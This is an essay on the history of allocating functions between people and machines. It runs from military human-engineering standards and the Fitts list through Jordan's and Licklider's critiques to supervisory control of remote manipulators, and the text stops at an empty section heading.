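By the 1960s, federal procurement rules required formal planning for the human side of large systems. The military specification MIL-H-46855B, *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1979), set out the work for contractors and subcontractors, from the first proposal to testing. Before building any hardware, a contractor had to determine, as far as practicable, whether some combination of equipment, software and people could meet the system's performance requirements. It also had to ensure that the demands on people did not exceed human capabilities. The results fed into early estimates of crew size, skills and training. Where human performance was critical, or a task looked unsafe, the contractor had to analyse the task further with the buyer's approval.

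This is a weaker test than the comparison rule. A contractor could pass it by showing that a person could do the job, even if a machine would have done it better. The standard that replaced the specification in 1994 is closer to the rule. One version of *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* tells contractors to start from the mission, identify the functions and find "the best allocation to personnel, equipment, software, or combinations thereof". The clause does not define "best", and it allows people and machines to share a function, which the comparison rule, read literally, does not.

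The Department of Defense issued the current version, MIL-STD-46855A, in May 2011 and added a notice in 2016. The standard's scope statement calls for human engineering "integrated with the total system engineering and development effort", in the same words as the 1979 text. The 1979 text already covered software design, and the 2011 text adds the related user interfaces.

Contractors who wanted to know how to find the best allocation had to consult the guidance, where the lists appear. De Winter and Dodou count a 1987 Defense Department document among the variations and extensions of the Fitts list. The handbook *MIL-HDBK-46855 Revision A* (1999) includes a "functions allocation screening worksheet", and the U.S. Air Force had its own standard, MIL-STD-1794, in which "Function Definition and Allocation" was a separate task ahead of task analysis. The requirement itself never explicitly stated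 the comparison rule. Contractors had to determine the best allocation but were left to find a method, and the lists were the best-known method available.

It is doubtful that many contractors allocated functions systematically. In 1979 and 1980 BioTechnology, Inc., a Virginia firm where H. E. Price worked, studied the research literature and the histories of recent weapon purchases for the Defense Department. In *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, Price and Pulliam reported that they could not find any case in which functions had been allocated systematically across a whole system, although the Department's regulations required it. They blamed the lack of a recognised method. Pulliam and colleagues added that the profession had no tradition of doing this work, so lessons from one project were not carried over to the next.

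NATO specialists were also dissatisfied a decade later. A study group reviewed the human-engineering techniques in use in different nations between 1988 and 1991 and judged function allocation the weakest class. Beevis and Essens (1997), in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation*, explained that most of the techniques only ranked man and machine as "better at" something, and that few such rankings could be related directly to system performance. The workshop that followed concluded that the approach had not changed significantly in thirty years. It recommended testing allocations early, using simulation and rapid prototypes.

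This seems to conflict with a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, cited by de Winter and Dodou, which found that the Fitts list and its variants were the most widely used technique for allocating functions. Both findings may be right, because a designer can consult a list about one difficult function without working through the whole system.

### Scoring the radar contact

In 1985, Price published a chart that keeps the comparison but changes how designers use it. The horizontal axis shows how well a person would perform a function and the vertical axis how well a machine would, each from unacceptable to excellent. Each function is a point on the chart, and its region determines how to treat it. Pulliam and colleagues had published an almost identical chart two years earlier and explained the reasoning behind each region.

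The table applies both methods to the radar contact, for an old set with a cluttered screen. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10. Scores below 4 are unacceptable, and two acceptable scores count as close if the higher is at most 25% above the lower.

| Function | Person | Machine | Comparison rule | Price's chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 8 | 5 | Person | Person preferred |
| Track | 3 | 9 | Machine | Machine, because a person is unacceptable |
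| Identify | 3 | 2 | Person | Redesign the function |
| Judge | 7 | 2 | Person | Person, because a machine is unacceptable |
| Act | 5 | 9 | Machine | Machine preferred |
| Assess | 8 | 9 | Machine | Either; decide on other grounds |

The methods agree on four of the six functions. For assessment, the comparison rule picks the machine because it scores one point higher. The chart leaves the choice open because the human and the machine would both do the job very well, so the designer can decide based on cost, operator preference or which arrangement has worked before.

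The rule and the chart differ more seriously on identification. The rule assigns it to the person, who is slightly less bad at it, and the table of assignments then looks complete. On the chart, identification falls in the corner where neither performer is acceptable, and Pulliam and colleagues advised designers to redesign such a function or include it only as a last resort. Their example was piloting an aircraft in the early days of flying. For the warship, redesign might mean fitting friendly aircraft with a device that answers the radar with a code, which makes identification easier for both person and machine. Liu and colleagues report Price's point that earlier methods contained the logical error of assuming that if a person is a poor controller, a machine must be a good one.

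The chart was one part of a longer procedure, which began with the functions that left no choice. Some had to be automated because the law required it, radiation kept people out, or the system had to react faster than anyone could. Others had to go to people, for instance those that involved working out a strategy or deciding what an event meant. The team used the comparison to allocate the remaining functions, then checked each human job against known human limits and asked whether an operator would find it acceptable. If the answer was no, they went back a step. Pulliam and colleagues also held that some considerations override the scores. They wrote that people must keep ultimate control of what they build and must know what the machine is doing, even where a machine is the equal of a person as a component.

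### The missing data

Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the chart's axes because, they explained, human performance and machine performance each combine several quantities that are hard to measure on one scale, so nobody could say where "unacceptable" ends. If that boundary moves from 4 to 3 in the radar example, the person becomes acceptable at identification and the advice changes from "redesign" to "give it to the operator", even though nobody's performance has changed. Liu and colleagues criticised Price on these grounds and thought the chart hardly usable in engineering practice.

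Price ran into the same problem in searching for existing methods. Military laboratories and their contractors had tried to make allocation more exact than a list allows. A Navy laboratory in San Diego published a method called HEFAM in 1969, and other groups wrote computer programs such as SAINT and the Human Operator Simulator. Price and Pulliam found that most of these either never reached a working form or needed large bodies of reference data "which do not yet exist", thirty years after the 1951 group had made measurement the first priority of its research programme. They also found that most allocation methods helped with tasks that combine perception and movement, such as tracking, but were little help with the thinking that makes up most of an operator's work in a nuclear plant or a spacecraft.

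Liu and colleagues proposed filling the gap with expert opinion. In their method, specialists make pairwise comparisons of person and machine on effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction and cost, and a standard calculation converts their answers into positions on Price's axes. Other researchers had applied the same calculation to fire control, drone control stations and spacecraft cockpits. The resulting numbers reflect only what experts believe about performance.

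De Winter and Dodou defend the list against such complaints by treating it as a scientific theory that explains the allocations people have already made. On that reading, it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when the machine surpasses the human and otherwise see no sense in doing so. They add that more exact models achieve their precision by covering less. One model they discuss uses the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long a car should delay messages to its driver, and they doubt that it would hold outside the laboratory. This is a fair defence of the list as history, but it does not help the designer of a particular warship, who still has to decide which functions to automate.

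### A test with a robot arm

In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology compared different ways of dividing one physical job between a person and a machine. They chose blending, in which a worker grinds damage off a surface such as a fan blade. The worker has to put the tool in the right place and press with the right force. The researchers read the Fitts list as favouring a human for position and a machine for force.

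Twenty-six people, 22 of them men, held handlebars on a robot arm and worked on a simulated surface, a computer screen lying flat under a clear plate. Black rectangles on the screen represented damage, which participants removed by pressing on them. Pressing with less than 5 newtons did nothing, more force removed the damage faster, and 40 newtons cleared a rectangle in two seconds. Pressing where there was no damage created some, which the researchers called overblending. Each participant did five trials under each of four arrangements, in a balanced order, and was told to work quickly and overblend as little as possible.

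| Position | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The baseline |
| Person | Robot | No better than the baseline on time or overblending; the most useful and satisfying in participants' ratings |
| Robot | Person | More overblending than with the roles reversed; the most frustrating |
| Robot | Robot, with a person supervising | The fastest, with the least overblending and physical effort; participants felt less useful and less engaged |

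The arrangement that follows the Fitts list did better than the reverse arrangement on most measures. Participants overblended less, found the work less tiring and frustrating, and felt more in charge of it. The two arrangements took about the same time. Participants lost much more of their sense of autonomy when they handed over control of position than when they handed over control of force, although the researchers measured this with a new questionnaire they had not fully validated. Mental effort did not differ significantly between any of the four arrangements.

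Mol and colleagues conclude that their results support applying Fitts's principles to a fixed division of physical work. The results do show that one split is better than the opposite split, but they give weaker support to the comparison rule, because the team never scored the person and the robot separately on each half of the job. The fully robotic arrangement had the best times and the least overblending, so a designer looking only at those measures would have given both functions to the robot. The researchers had tuned the robot to work near the limit of what a person could physically achieve. They had also programmed it to move off the damage at set points, so that the supervisor would have errors to catch by pressing a button.

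The robot also followed a path that the experimenters had laid out over the damage in advance, so it never had to find the damage or decide what counted as damage. A designer using the 1951 list would expect a person to do that part of the job better.

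## The objection that people and machines are complementary

Jordan thought better data would not fix the comparison rule, because the mistake was comparing people with machines at all. His argument, published in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in June 1963, began with a complaint by two specialists, Swain and Wohl, that ten years of work since the 1951 report had produced no adequate method for dividing functions between men and machines. Jordan saw a parallel in the ether, the invisible substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Their observations were sound, but according to Jordan they made no progress until Einstein kept the observations and dropped the concept. Jordan likewise accepted every fact in the Fitts list but rejected how designers used it.

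### How comparison leads to replacement

Jordan traced the idea of comparing people and machines to Craik, who had recommended describing the operator in the same engineering terms as the rest of the system. Tustin's equation for the gunner is one such description.

The argument runs as follows. To compare a person with a machine on some function, a designer must describe what both of them do in the same terms. The terms have to be mathematical, since that is how engineers describe machines. But once engineers have a formula for what the person does, they can generally build a machine that does it more efficiently. Let $C$ be the functions on which designers can compare people with machines, $D$ the functions they can describe mathematically, and $M$ the functions that machines can do better. Then

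$$C \subseteq D \subseteq M.$$

The machine does better than the person in every comparison that anyone can make. Whatever people do better lies outside $C$, where the two can't be compared, so a designer who relies on comparison never learns which functions to give to people.

Jordan found this conclusion partly stated by Birmingham and Taylor, who had written that man, mathematically speaking, is "best when doing least". Jordan pointed out that the least man can do is nothing, which implied that designers should remove him altogether. He thought this followed from the premises but was ridiculous, and took this as proof that something was wrong with the premises.

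The history of gunnery fits the argument well, since engineers could write equations for tracking, and tracking was the first function they handed to machines. But the argument has a gap, because "describe" can mean giving a score or giving a procedure. Comparing a lookout with a radar set requires only a score for each, such as the share of aircraft missed. Building a replacement for the lookout in 1963 also required a procedure for telling an aircraft from a cloud. Similarly, the 1951 group could measure how faint a sound the ear picks up but had no microphone to match it. So $C \subseteq D$ is plausible if a description is a score, and $D \subseteq M$ is plausible if it is a procedure, but Jordan needs both to hold for the same meaning.

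### What Jordan wanted from people

Jordan reduced the various versions of the list to one contrast: people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. He therefore saw them as complementary and thought designers should ask how one can support the other in getting a task done. In his view, it then made no sense to speak of allocating whole tasks, because a task consists of activities that people and machines share.

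Jordan's guidelines for dividing tasks between people and machines depend on what the machine is for. A tool extends a person's senses or strength, and should make the work moderately difficult, since people get bored when a job is too easy and tired when it is too hard. A production machine replaces the person. Jordan preferred production machines for repetitive work in predictable surroundings, and a person with good tools wherever something might happen that the designer had not anticipated.

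Jordan's contrast between flexibility and consistency is still a way of dividing tasks between people and machines, so De Winter and Dodou have a point when they count it as a reduced form of the Fitts list. Jordan broke with the list more clearly when writing about breakdowns, responsibility and motivation.

Production machines fail, and if the job is critical a person has to be able to take it over. He will do it less well than the machine, but well enough, because human performance tends to get worse gradually, while a machine stops or does the job wrong. Jordan complained that designers made this impossible by treating the man as a link in a chain and giving him only the information his link required. When the system broke down, he was as helpless as any other part. In the radar example, an operator who only identifies contacts may see course and speed as two numbers from the tracking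 software. If the software fails, he can plot the track by hand only if the designers have also given him the raw echoes and he has had some practice with them. Jordan accepted that this backup would require features that a system with perfect machines would not need. The 1951 group had doubted that a human monitor could take over in an emergency, and Jordan argued that systems should be designed so that he could.

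He also held that nobody can make a machine responsible for anything. Every activity, even one that a machine performs perfectly, therefore needs a named person who answers for it and has the means to control it. In his experience, people in automated systems often did not know who was supposed to act when something unexpected happened.

Jordan's last point was about motivation, which he thought human engineering had neglected most. An operator uses his judgment, learns and takes responsibility only if the task itself challenges him, and designers remove that challenge when they leave him as little as possible to do. Jordan wrote that people who have to work like machines notice they are being used stupidly and resist, openly or quietly.

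Jordan offered no experiment to support this. In the robot-arm test by Mol and colleagues, participants felt less useful when they only supervised, even though that arrangement gave the best performance. A few laboratory trials cannot show what happens to a supervisor after a year of supervising, which is when Jordan expected problems.

### Jordan and RAND

Jordan probably worked for RAND, a research corporation in Santa Monica that did much of its work for the Air Force. RAND published his papers in the two years before the article appeared. *Human Factors Aspects in Maintainability* (1961), a talk to quality-control engineers in Philadelphia, covered the design of equipment that people can maintain and the training and tools they need to maintain it. In *International Relations and the Psychologist* (1962), he asked whether academic psychology had anything to contribute to world politics.

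In air defence experiments from 1952 to 1954, RAND psychologists and programmers simulated an Air Force radar station under enemy attack to watch how the crew behaved, according to the historical study *Simulating Systems Expertise*. The psychologists had trouble staying detached from what they were studying because the simulation required them to intervene constantly. RAND staff also worked directly on function allocation. *Human factors in systems research* (1961) lists the allocation of tasks to men and machines first among its techniques for studying people in large systems.

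Maintenance looks like a closer source for Jordan's idea of the stranded operator than the experiments with air-defence crews, which nothing connects to his article. Swain and Wohl had been writing about test and checkout equipment, which technicians use to find out whether other equipment works, and Jordan had been lecturing on maintenance less than two years earlier. Maintenance would also suit his argument, since maintenance crews work on machines that have broken down.

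### A partnership with the computer

Three years before Jordan, Licklider (1960), also a psychologist, started from the same differences between people and machines but reached a different conclusion. He took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* from biology, and expected people and computers to become partners almost as close as the fig tree and the one insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae depend on the fig for food, so neither species can reproduce without the other.

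The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for most of the background work, and the examples reflect the military interest. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computers of the day. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and the following week gets a sheet of numbers twenty feet long that only suggests a tactic worth simulating. Licklider thought that a company president has time for briefings, but that a commander should not count on more than ten minutes for a critical decision.

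To find out what a computer might do for a thinking person, J. C. R. Licklider looked for a study of how scientists spend their working hours, like the time-and-motion studies done in factories. He found none, so he kept records of his own work in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of what he had regarded as thinking time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures, after which he found the answer in a few seconds.

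This evidence is thin. Licklider had a sample of one, which he knew was inadequate, and he cut back his record-keeping when it turned out to be his main activity. His more interesting finding, which does not depend on the percentage, was that he had been choosing which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was manageable. Under the comparison rule, a designer starts from a given list of functions. If that list depends on what the machines can do, a designer who works through today's functions will miss those that people would take on with better help.

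Licklider drew up his own comparison, and warned that a rigorous version would need many qualifications.

| | People | Computers of 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy | Noisy, and slow to take in or give out information | Very fast and very accurate |
| Operations at one time | Many parallel channels in the nervous system | One or a few elementary operations |
| Response to new information | Reprogram themselves as it arrives | Follow the program they started with |
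| Language | Redundant, built around objects and actions, with 20 to 60 symbols | Without redundancy, usually with two symbols |
| Instructions they need | A goal, and a way of knowing when they have reached it | Every step, in order |

Licklider's second row contradicts the Fitts list, which rates machines as better at doing many things at once. But the 1951 group was comparing conscious attention with a roomful of equipment, while Licklider was comparing nerve cells with a single digital computer. The difference shows how much a general statement about people and machines depends on what the writer is picturing.

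From these differences he worked out what each would contribute. People would set the goals, think of hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable events, which together are often too likely to ignore. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work that fills the time between decisions. It could make elementary evaluations of a proposed course of action where there was enough data for statistics. It would also help with diagnosis and pattern-matching where it could, in a secondary role.

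So far this is a division of labour that the 1951 group could have accepted. It even rests on a comparison, since Licklider argued that machines could do most of his clerical work more effectively than he could. In such a division, the designer decides beforehand who does each function, and each side does its part and passes on the result. In the partnership Licklider wanted, the person and the computer would go back and forth over the same problem by trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning or turning up something unexpected. He thought there were some problems that nobody could even formulate without that help. He expected the two contributions to blend in places so that no analyst could separate them, as when both find a relevant precedent and the computer then suggests what the person already had in mind. He did not think this far-fetched, because computers in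 SAGE, the Air Force's air-defence network, were already suggesting courses of action.

When the job of identifying a radar contact is divided between operator and computer, the software proposes an identity and the operator accepts or changes it. An operator working in partnership with the computer might instead ask whether an airliner avoiding a storm would fly the contact's odd course. The computer lays the track over the weather map, and the operator sees that the storm is too far north to explain the course and asks about something else. No designer could have written that exchange down as a list of functions.

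Licklider called systems that fall short of this "humanly extended machines". As in the left-over approach, their operators mainly do what engineers found infeasible to automate, and are there more to help than to be helped.

Licklider thought people and computers complemented each other because of the state of the technology, and he did not expect this to be permanent. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military importance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years for building the partnership and fifteen for using it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. After that, he was willing to concede most thinking to the machines. Jordan, by contrast, seems to have believed that the difference between people and machines was permanent. He reprinted his 1963 article in *Themes in Speculative Psychology* (1968), a collection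 with a chapter on why we cannot build "thinking machines".

### Second thoughts from two of the list's authors

Fitts described Jordan's paradox in 1962, a year before Jordan published it. He wrote that if we understand how a man performs a function, we have a mathematical model of it, and the model should let us build a device or program a computer to perform the function at least as well. His conclusion was nearly the opposite of Jordan's. If nobody can build a machine to match a man at something, Fitts reasoned, that "simply indicates our ignorance" of basic questions in psychology. On this view, the human column of the list contains the functions that psychologists had not yet explained, and it should shrink as they explain more.

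Fitts also criticized his own earlier work, writing that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make a list and calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". By then he and the list's best-known critic agreed that it was not much use for design, though Fitts still thought that people and machines were in principle comparable.

Chapanis, who had co-authored the 1951 report, followed in 1965 with his own criticism in *On the Allocation of Functions Between Men and Machines*. He thought general comparisons of people and machines were useful only in an elementary way, as a reminder of what each is like, and were of little help with a practical problem.

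General comparisons of people and machines are often wrong in the particular case. Whether a person or a machine detects something better depends on the signal, the machine and the conditions. A designer also doesn't always need the best performer. If a clerk and a machine can both sort the day's mail by evening, it hardly matters which is faster, and the designer can choose on cost, weight, reliability or the supply of trained people. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) had similarly argued that, in office work, the choice between man and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences as programmers solved the technical problems.

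Chapanis also argued that a society's values affect the decision. A country with high unemployment may reasonably divide a job differently from a country short of labour, even if the machine performs identically in both. Because technology keeps changing, designers also have to revisit the decision.

These objections are less dramatic than Jordan's but harder to answer, because they hold whether or not engineers can describe human work mathematically, and even perfect performance measurements would not resolve them. *Function allocation in complex systems* extends them to the whole organisation and proposes involving the people who commission and pay for a system as well as those who design and use it. Chapanis did not provide a way to weigh cost, values and performance against one another, so his designer is better informed but has no procedure to follow.

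### The list as a theory of what gets automated

The Fitts list survived even though two of its own authors were against it. De Winter and Dodou tried to explain why, and their explanation is also the best defence the list has had. They treat it as a theory of allocations already made, and assess it by six criteria that psychologists developed for judging models of the mind.

| Criterion | What it asks | The case for the list |
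|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Are the assumptions plausible? | Designers automate to gain precision, power, speed or savings |
| Explanatory adequacy | Does the explanation fit what is known? | The eleven statements are consistent and rest on research into overload, fatigue, boredom and memory |
| Interpretability | Do the parts make sense? | Anyone can understand it; there are no equations or linked functions |
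| Simplicity | Is it as simple as the facts allow? | Sheridan knew of no allocation model that had replaced it for simplicity |
| Descriptive adequacy | Does it describe the data? | In aircraft, robots and cars, machines mostly do the routine control and people diagnose, plan and decide |
| Generalisability | Does it predict new cases? | It covers physical and mental work, and sixty years later operators still kept track of the bigger picture |

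Critics had complained that the list omits motivation, learning, cost, safety, organisation and much else. De Winter and Dodou answer that a good theory leaves things out, because a model with enough variables can fit any case, so its fit proves nothing. They apply the same standard to complementarity. It offers useful insight into what designers should consider, but it gives no explicit answer to whether a particular function should be automated, and it is hard to say what observation would refute it. They cite Gavan Lintern's objection that anyone who wants engineers to listen cannot just abandon the question of who does what. They also cite Sheridan's remark that researchers had yet to define cooperation between people and machines in usable terms.

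This is a serious charge against Jordan, because a designer who is told that the operator and the software should complement each other in identifying contacts still does not know whether to automate the reading of the radio reply. The later record does not support his diagnosis either. If comparing people with machines had held the field back, as the ether had held back physics, his alternative should have freed it. Yet half a century later the engineer Missy Cummings (2014) wrote in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that there had been little progress in balancing roles between people and computers. Jordan might have replied that designers never stopped comparing the two, and he would have been largely right, since the Fitts list remained popular.

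The defence is weaker on the paradox itself. De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious because the 1951 group credited people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanistically, such as inductive reasoning. But the group wrote only that no one had yet built a machine that reasons inductively, which describes the state of engineering in 1951. Later in the same article, de Winter and Dodou note that machine learning has brought inductive reasoning to computers. They also credit the 1951 report with foreseeing later worries about automation, but those warnings appear elsewhere in the report, not in the list.

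The claim that the list describes actual practice has a different problem. Machines do tend to do the routine work and people the diagnosis, but the left-over approach predicts the same pattern, because routine work is also the cheapest to automate. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need cases where they predict different allocations, such as a function that people do better but machines do more cheaply. If designers automate it anyway, superiority did not decide the allocation. De Winter and Dodou count cost among the ways a machine can surpass a person, so the theory can account for such a case. This also makes the theory much harder to refute, which was their complaint about complementarity.

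Even if the theory accurately describes how designers allocate functions, it doesn't show how they should. In the earlier invented example of tracking and identification, the theory would correctly predict that designers give the tracking to the machine, even though the whole system performs better when the operator does both. De Winter and Dodou mostly keep the two questions separate, and they state that the theory is not meant to guide engineering decisions. But they also write that where the machine surpasses the human, "the function must be automated". Nothing in the six criteria supports that "must", because a theory can be simple, general and accurate while describing a habit that engineers would do better to drop.

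### Machines that learn

Jordan assumed that engineers can generally build a machine for any function they can describe mathematically. Machine learning is consistent with this, but it undermines the companion idea that a function nobody can describe must stay with people. The psychologist James Reason combined the two ideas in 1987, in a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote. He wrote that a machine should perform a task if someone can describe it exactly, and that otherwise the task needs the ill-defined flexibility of a human being.

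A system that learns to recognise faces does not fit either half. Engineers supply many labelled photographs and a way of scoring the answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program until it scores well, so nobody has to write down how people recognise a face. In 2011, De Winter and Dodou already listed face recognition, lip-reading and answering general-knowledge questions among the things that computers did better than people under certain conditions. Such systems also weaken Fitts's inference that building the machine would have to wait until psychologists understood the man, since engineers have built machines that recognise faces without settling how people do it.

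Machine learning strengthens the first part of Jordan's argument. Its weak point was that a score is enough to compare people with machines but not to build a machine. With machine learning, a score and enough examples are often sufficient to build one. A designer who can measure how well operators identify aircraft, and who has recorded thousands of their decisions, has most of what she needs to train a replacement. Jordan's prediction that comparison tends to lead to replacement therefore applies to far more work now than in 1963, including much of the work he expected to remain human.

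The supply of examples matters, though, and examples are scarcest for the events that Jordan and Licklider both reserved for people. An air-defence command can train software on years of ordinary civil traffic, but it may have only a handful of recordings of real attacks, by an enemy who has since changed his methods. With so few cases, it cannot reliably measure how well either the software or its operators would do in the next attack.

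## Supervisory control and the ten levels of automation

Comparisons of people with machines mostly assumed that both were in the same place, such as at a gun or in a control room. Engineers who built remotely controlled arms worked on jobs where the person was away from the task, often with a slow or noisy link to the machine. Asking which did the job better was little help, since the machine was at the site without the person's judgment. The engineers had to decide how much the machine should do before it stopped for new instructions.

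A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. Engineers at Argonne, an American nuclear laboratory, began developing such arms in the 1940s to handle radioactive material. The operator moves a "master" arm, and a "slave" arm behind the shielding copies the movement. In the better models, the operator also feels any resistance the slave arm meets. These arms work well through a thick wall but badly across space, because the operator sees and feels everything late.

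### Moving and waiting

William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan of MIT explained the problem to other engineers in the magazine IEEE Spectrum (1967). Ferrell had found that operators cope with a delay by making a short move without seeing its result, then stopping until the picture catches up. They stay accurate, but the job takes much longer. If it needs $N$ moves lasting $m$ seconds each on average, and the signal takes $\tau$ seconds to go out and come back, the total time is roughly

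$$T = N(m + \tau).$$

A hypothetical job of 20 moves at 3 seconds each takes a minute on the operator's own bench. With the arm on the Moon, where $\tau$ is 2.6 seconds, it takes 112 seconds. The article gives 188 seconds for Mars, which is about the one-way signal time when the planet is closest. The round trip takes twice that, so the job would take over two hours.

Since nobody can shorten the delay $\tau$, a designer can save time by reducing $N$, the number of commands. If the arm can carry out four longer commands by itself, at 15 seconds each, the Mars job takes 26 minutes. On the Moon the saving is only about 40 seconds.

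Ferrell and Sheridan called this arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals for a computer, watches it and occasionally steps in, while the computer closes the control loop. In their design, a computer next to the arm reads the touch sensors and corrects the arm's movements without waiting for the operator. A second computer, next to the operator, can hold a model of the distant arm, so the operator can try a command and see at once roughly what it will do.

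The operator needs two ways of giving orders. Some orders are easiest to give by demonstration, so one early controller was a jointed frame that he wore on his shoulder and moved as he wanted the arm to move. The engineers called such commands analogic. Other orders, such as "stop if you touch something", are easier to give with a button or a typed word. The engineers called these commands symbolic.

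A fully independent robot would also avoid the delay, but it would have to plan everything itself, and planning quickly becomes unmanageable. *Spectrum*'s example is a pair of jaws that must move one block past another. If the jaws and each block can occupy ten positions on each of two axes, and the jaws can be open or closed, there are $200 \times 100 \times 100 = 2{,}000{,}000$ possible arrangements to search. If a person first orders the machine to move the second block out of the way, and then to move the first, each search involves only the jaws and one block, or 20,000 arrangements. Setting a sensible intermediate goal takes the person little effort and makes each search a hundred times smaller.

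The first results were mixed. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) had people use simulated jaws on a screen to pick up a block and lower it into a narrow hole. They could leave three parts of the job to automatic routines: grasping and lifting, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing. The routines reduced visual demand more than they saved time, and people needed more training to use them than to steer the jaws directly. According to IEEE Spectrum, the subjects did worse on the part they still did by hand, apparently because they used the help to reduce their own effort. When the routines had faults, operators kept calling up the display to check on them.

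### What the Navy wanted under the sea

Several government bodies paid for this work. A NASA grant supported *Supervisory control of manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967), a conference paper. The Air Force paid for McCandlish's experiment. Its Decision Sciences Laboratory wanted information systems that could train their own operators, and McCandlish regarded remote manipulation as a simple, easily studied case of a person directing automatic routines.

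The ten levels appear in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a 188-page report funded by the Office of Naval Research under contract N00014-77-C-0256. The report covers work done from March 1977 to June 1978. It reviews how people control undersea vehicles and their arms, with an emphasis on searching and on recovering and manipulating objects. William Verplank had worked on the shoulder controller ten years earlier.

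The Navy had seen what such vehicles could do after an accident in 1966, when the United States lost a hydrogen bomb off Palomares, Spain. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) begins with this accident. The bomb lay on a steep slope at the edge of an undersea canyon, with its parachute still attached and drifting in the current. The crewed submersible *Alvin* got tangled while marking the spot, and afterwards its crew kept it at a distance. CURV, an unmanned vehicle controlled from the surface, attached the lines and raised the bomb.

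The general argument for unmanned vehicles was that sending people underwater was costly and dangerous. A vehicle that can dive to 6,100 metres can reach 98 per cent of the ocean floor, but one that carries people there needs a pressure hull, life support and backup systems. Divers could not go nearly as deep, but where they could work, they were about four times as fast as any remote arm, whether its operator was in a submersible or on a ship. Divers were also more covert, which would matter more to a navy than to an oil company.

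The link to the surface was the weak point. A long cable is heavy and drags in the water. An acoustic link leaves the vehicle free to swim, but sound takes about a second to travel 1,600 metres, and the acoustic links of the time carried only about a hundredth as much information as an optical fibre. Brooks and Sheridan estimated that a coarse television picture would take two seconds to transmit. At 1,600 metres, an operator would therefore wait four seconds to see the result of a movement: one for the command to reach the vehicle, one for the start of the picture to reach the surface and two for the rest of the picture to arrive. The Naval Ocean Systems Center was developing a supervisory-controlled arm for a free-swimming submersible of this kind.

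The work had both civil and military funding. MIT Sea Grant, a civil programme supported by the Department of Commerce, paid for the hardware and software of the laboratory's own supervisory arm. The Navy contract paid for experiments on people using the arm and for some of the theory.

### Sharing control and trading it

The MIT group gave the operator four roles. In planning, he looks things up in the computer's memory or tries an action on a model. In ordering, he tells the teleoperator to act. In monitoring, he watches what the teleoperator does and adjusts the computer. In intervening, he takes the controls himself.

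When the operator orders the machine to act, he can share control with the computer or trade it. They share control if both work on the same task at the same time. For example, the operator might steer a container while the computer keeps it upright so that nothing spills. They trade control if the operator hands over the whole task and the computer does it alone until it finishes or gets stuck, or until he takes the task back. Wartime aided laying was shared control in this sense, because the gunner and the motor moved the sight together.

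In shared control, the computer can relieve the operator of some of his work or extend what he can do beyond his normal limits. When he trades control to the computer, it can stand by as a backup in case he fails, or replace him.

Sheridan justified the combination by calling people and robots complementary, a term Jordan might have used. He explained that engineers automate what they understand and can predict, and "hope the human supervisor will take care of" the rest. This is close to the left-over approach, but supervisory control improves on it in one way, because the operator also decides when to use the automatic part and can take over from it.

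### Taking a nut off a bolt

Thurston Brooks, a student of Sheridan's, built a working example called SUPERMAN, short for "supervisory manipulation". It connected an Argonne master-slave arm to a small computer. The operator programmed a job by moving the arm to each position and pressing a button to record it. Other buttons added instructions such as "grasp" and "go to". The program for removing a nut had fourteen lines.

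| Lines | Instruction | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat positions as relative | Starts from wherever the operator has placed the hand |
| 2–3 | Label 1; first recorded position | Puts its jaws around the nut |
| 4 | Grasp with force 200 | Grips the nut |
| 5 | Second recorded position | Turns the nut half a turn |
| 6 | Move −300 along the bolt | Pulls back gently |
| 7–9 | If the force exceeds 100, go to label 2; otherwise go to label 3 | Checks whether the nut resists the pull |
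| 10–13 | Label 2; move back 300; open; go to label 1 | Lets go and returns for another half-turn |
| 14 | Label 3 | Stops, holding the loose nut |

All of the program's decision-making is in line 7. The computer has no visual information about the nut and no data on the bolt's length, so it keeps turning the nut until a pull meets little resistance.

The first line matters because the operator does not know beforehand where the next nut will be or which way it will point. Let $H_0$ be a matrix that describes the position and angle of the hand at the start of the lesson, and $H_k$ the same for the $k$th recorded position. If the operator later places the hand on a different nut, at $G_0$, the computer moves it to

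$$G_k = G_0 H_0^{-1} H_k.$$

The product $H_0^{-1}H_k$ is the $k$th position measured from the first, and multiplying by $G_0$ applies it to the new nut. If the bolt used to stand upright and now sticks out of a wall, the arm pulls sideways instead of up. The operator finds the nut and lines up the hand with it, which was the hard part for computers in 1979.

A second program dropped the nut into a box. It used fixed positions because the box was always in the same place relative to the arm. The operator could join the two programs and run them with one button. If the arm hit something, the computer backed it away, sounded a series of beeps and waited for instructions.

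Taking over in the middle of a job was difficult because the slave moved while the computer worked, but the master stayed where the operator had left it. If the slave had simply started copying the master again, it would have jumped. Brooks let the operator take control by pulling on the master. The gap between the arms stayed the same at first, and then the computer gradually closed it while the operator worked. Closing it too fast disturbed his movements, while closing it too slowly left him working with a misaligned arm for the whole emergency.

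### Brooks's experiments

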